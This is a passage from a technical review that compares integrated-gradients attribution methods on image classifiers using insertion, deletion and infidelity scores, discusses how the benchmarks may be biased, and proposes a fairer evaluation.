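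| ResNet-50 | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.344 | 0.420 | 0.493 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.359 | 0.413 | 0.528 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.263 | 0.276 | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.498 |
| VGG-19 | 0.280 | 0.243 | 0.320 | 0.384 | 0.469 |

Manifold IG does worse than plain IG on five of the six networks, though often by less than the uncertainty. The separate insertion and deletion scores have 95% intervals of roughly ±0.01 to ±0.02. Guided IG does better than both on every network, as it did on ImageNet in the other study. The two groups thus ranked these three methods in much the same order, even though they filled the holes in their test images differently.

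Blur IG's first place is less reliable, because its path runs from a blurred photograph to a sharp one and the test removes pixels by blurring them. Martino and Tschiatschek point out that this similarity may favour Blur IG. FRInGe also has an advantage, because they tuned its settings for insertion, deletion and infidelity on some of the benchmark's photographs.

Their preferred measure, magnitude aligned scoring, also accounts for the size of the attributions. For example, if the restored pixels hold 40% of the total attribution, the score falls unless the classifier has recovered about 40% of its confidence. On the insertion version, FRInGe had the highest average among the published methods on five of six networks. Manifold IG scored slightly higher than IG on three networks and slightly lower on the other three.

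Infidelity is the one measure on which Manifold IG beat IG on all six networks, as it had in 2024. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.058, against 0.104 for IG. But FRInGe also scored 0.058, and both IG2 and SmoothGrad scored 0.057. Such different maps are unlikely to predict the classifier's response equally well. Their values are probably so small that they predict almost no change, so they all score about the same as a blank map. Geodesic IG's infidelity on the same network was 3,810, which must mostly reflect the scale of its values.

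The large differences in infidelity from 2024 may partly have the same cause, since Zaher and colleagues do not report the size of the attributions. Their formula for maximum sensitivity also gives lower values to maps with smaller numbers. Martino and Tschiatschek avoided that problem by first scaling every map to the same length, but they used the measure only to compare FRInGe with IG. IG was more stable on four of the six networks.

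FRInGe has no decoder, but it penalises rough changes to the image in two ways. With both penalties removed and its other settings retuned, its insertion score on ResNet-18 fell from 0.492 to 0.347 and its deletion score worsened from 0.130 to 0.207. The difference between the two scores dropped from 0.362 to 0.140, below plain IG's 0.237. Penalising rough changes can therefore make a large difference in these tests without any model of natural images, which gives some support to the idea that the latent code helps Guided IG mainly by making its maps smoother.

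The two 2026 studies tested shortened versions of Manifold IG, with two and three rounds of refinement, so no one has yet tested the original method on insertion and deletion with ordinary classifiers. A fair test would compare the full search with the straight line between the same latent codes, the pixel blend between the same two decoded endpoints, and the pixel blend between the real images. It would also need to scale all the maps the same way before computing infidelity.
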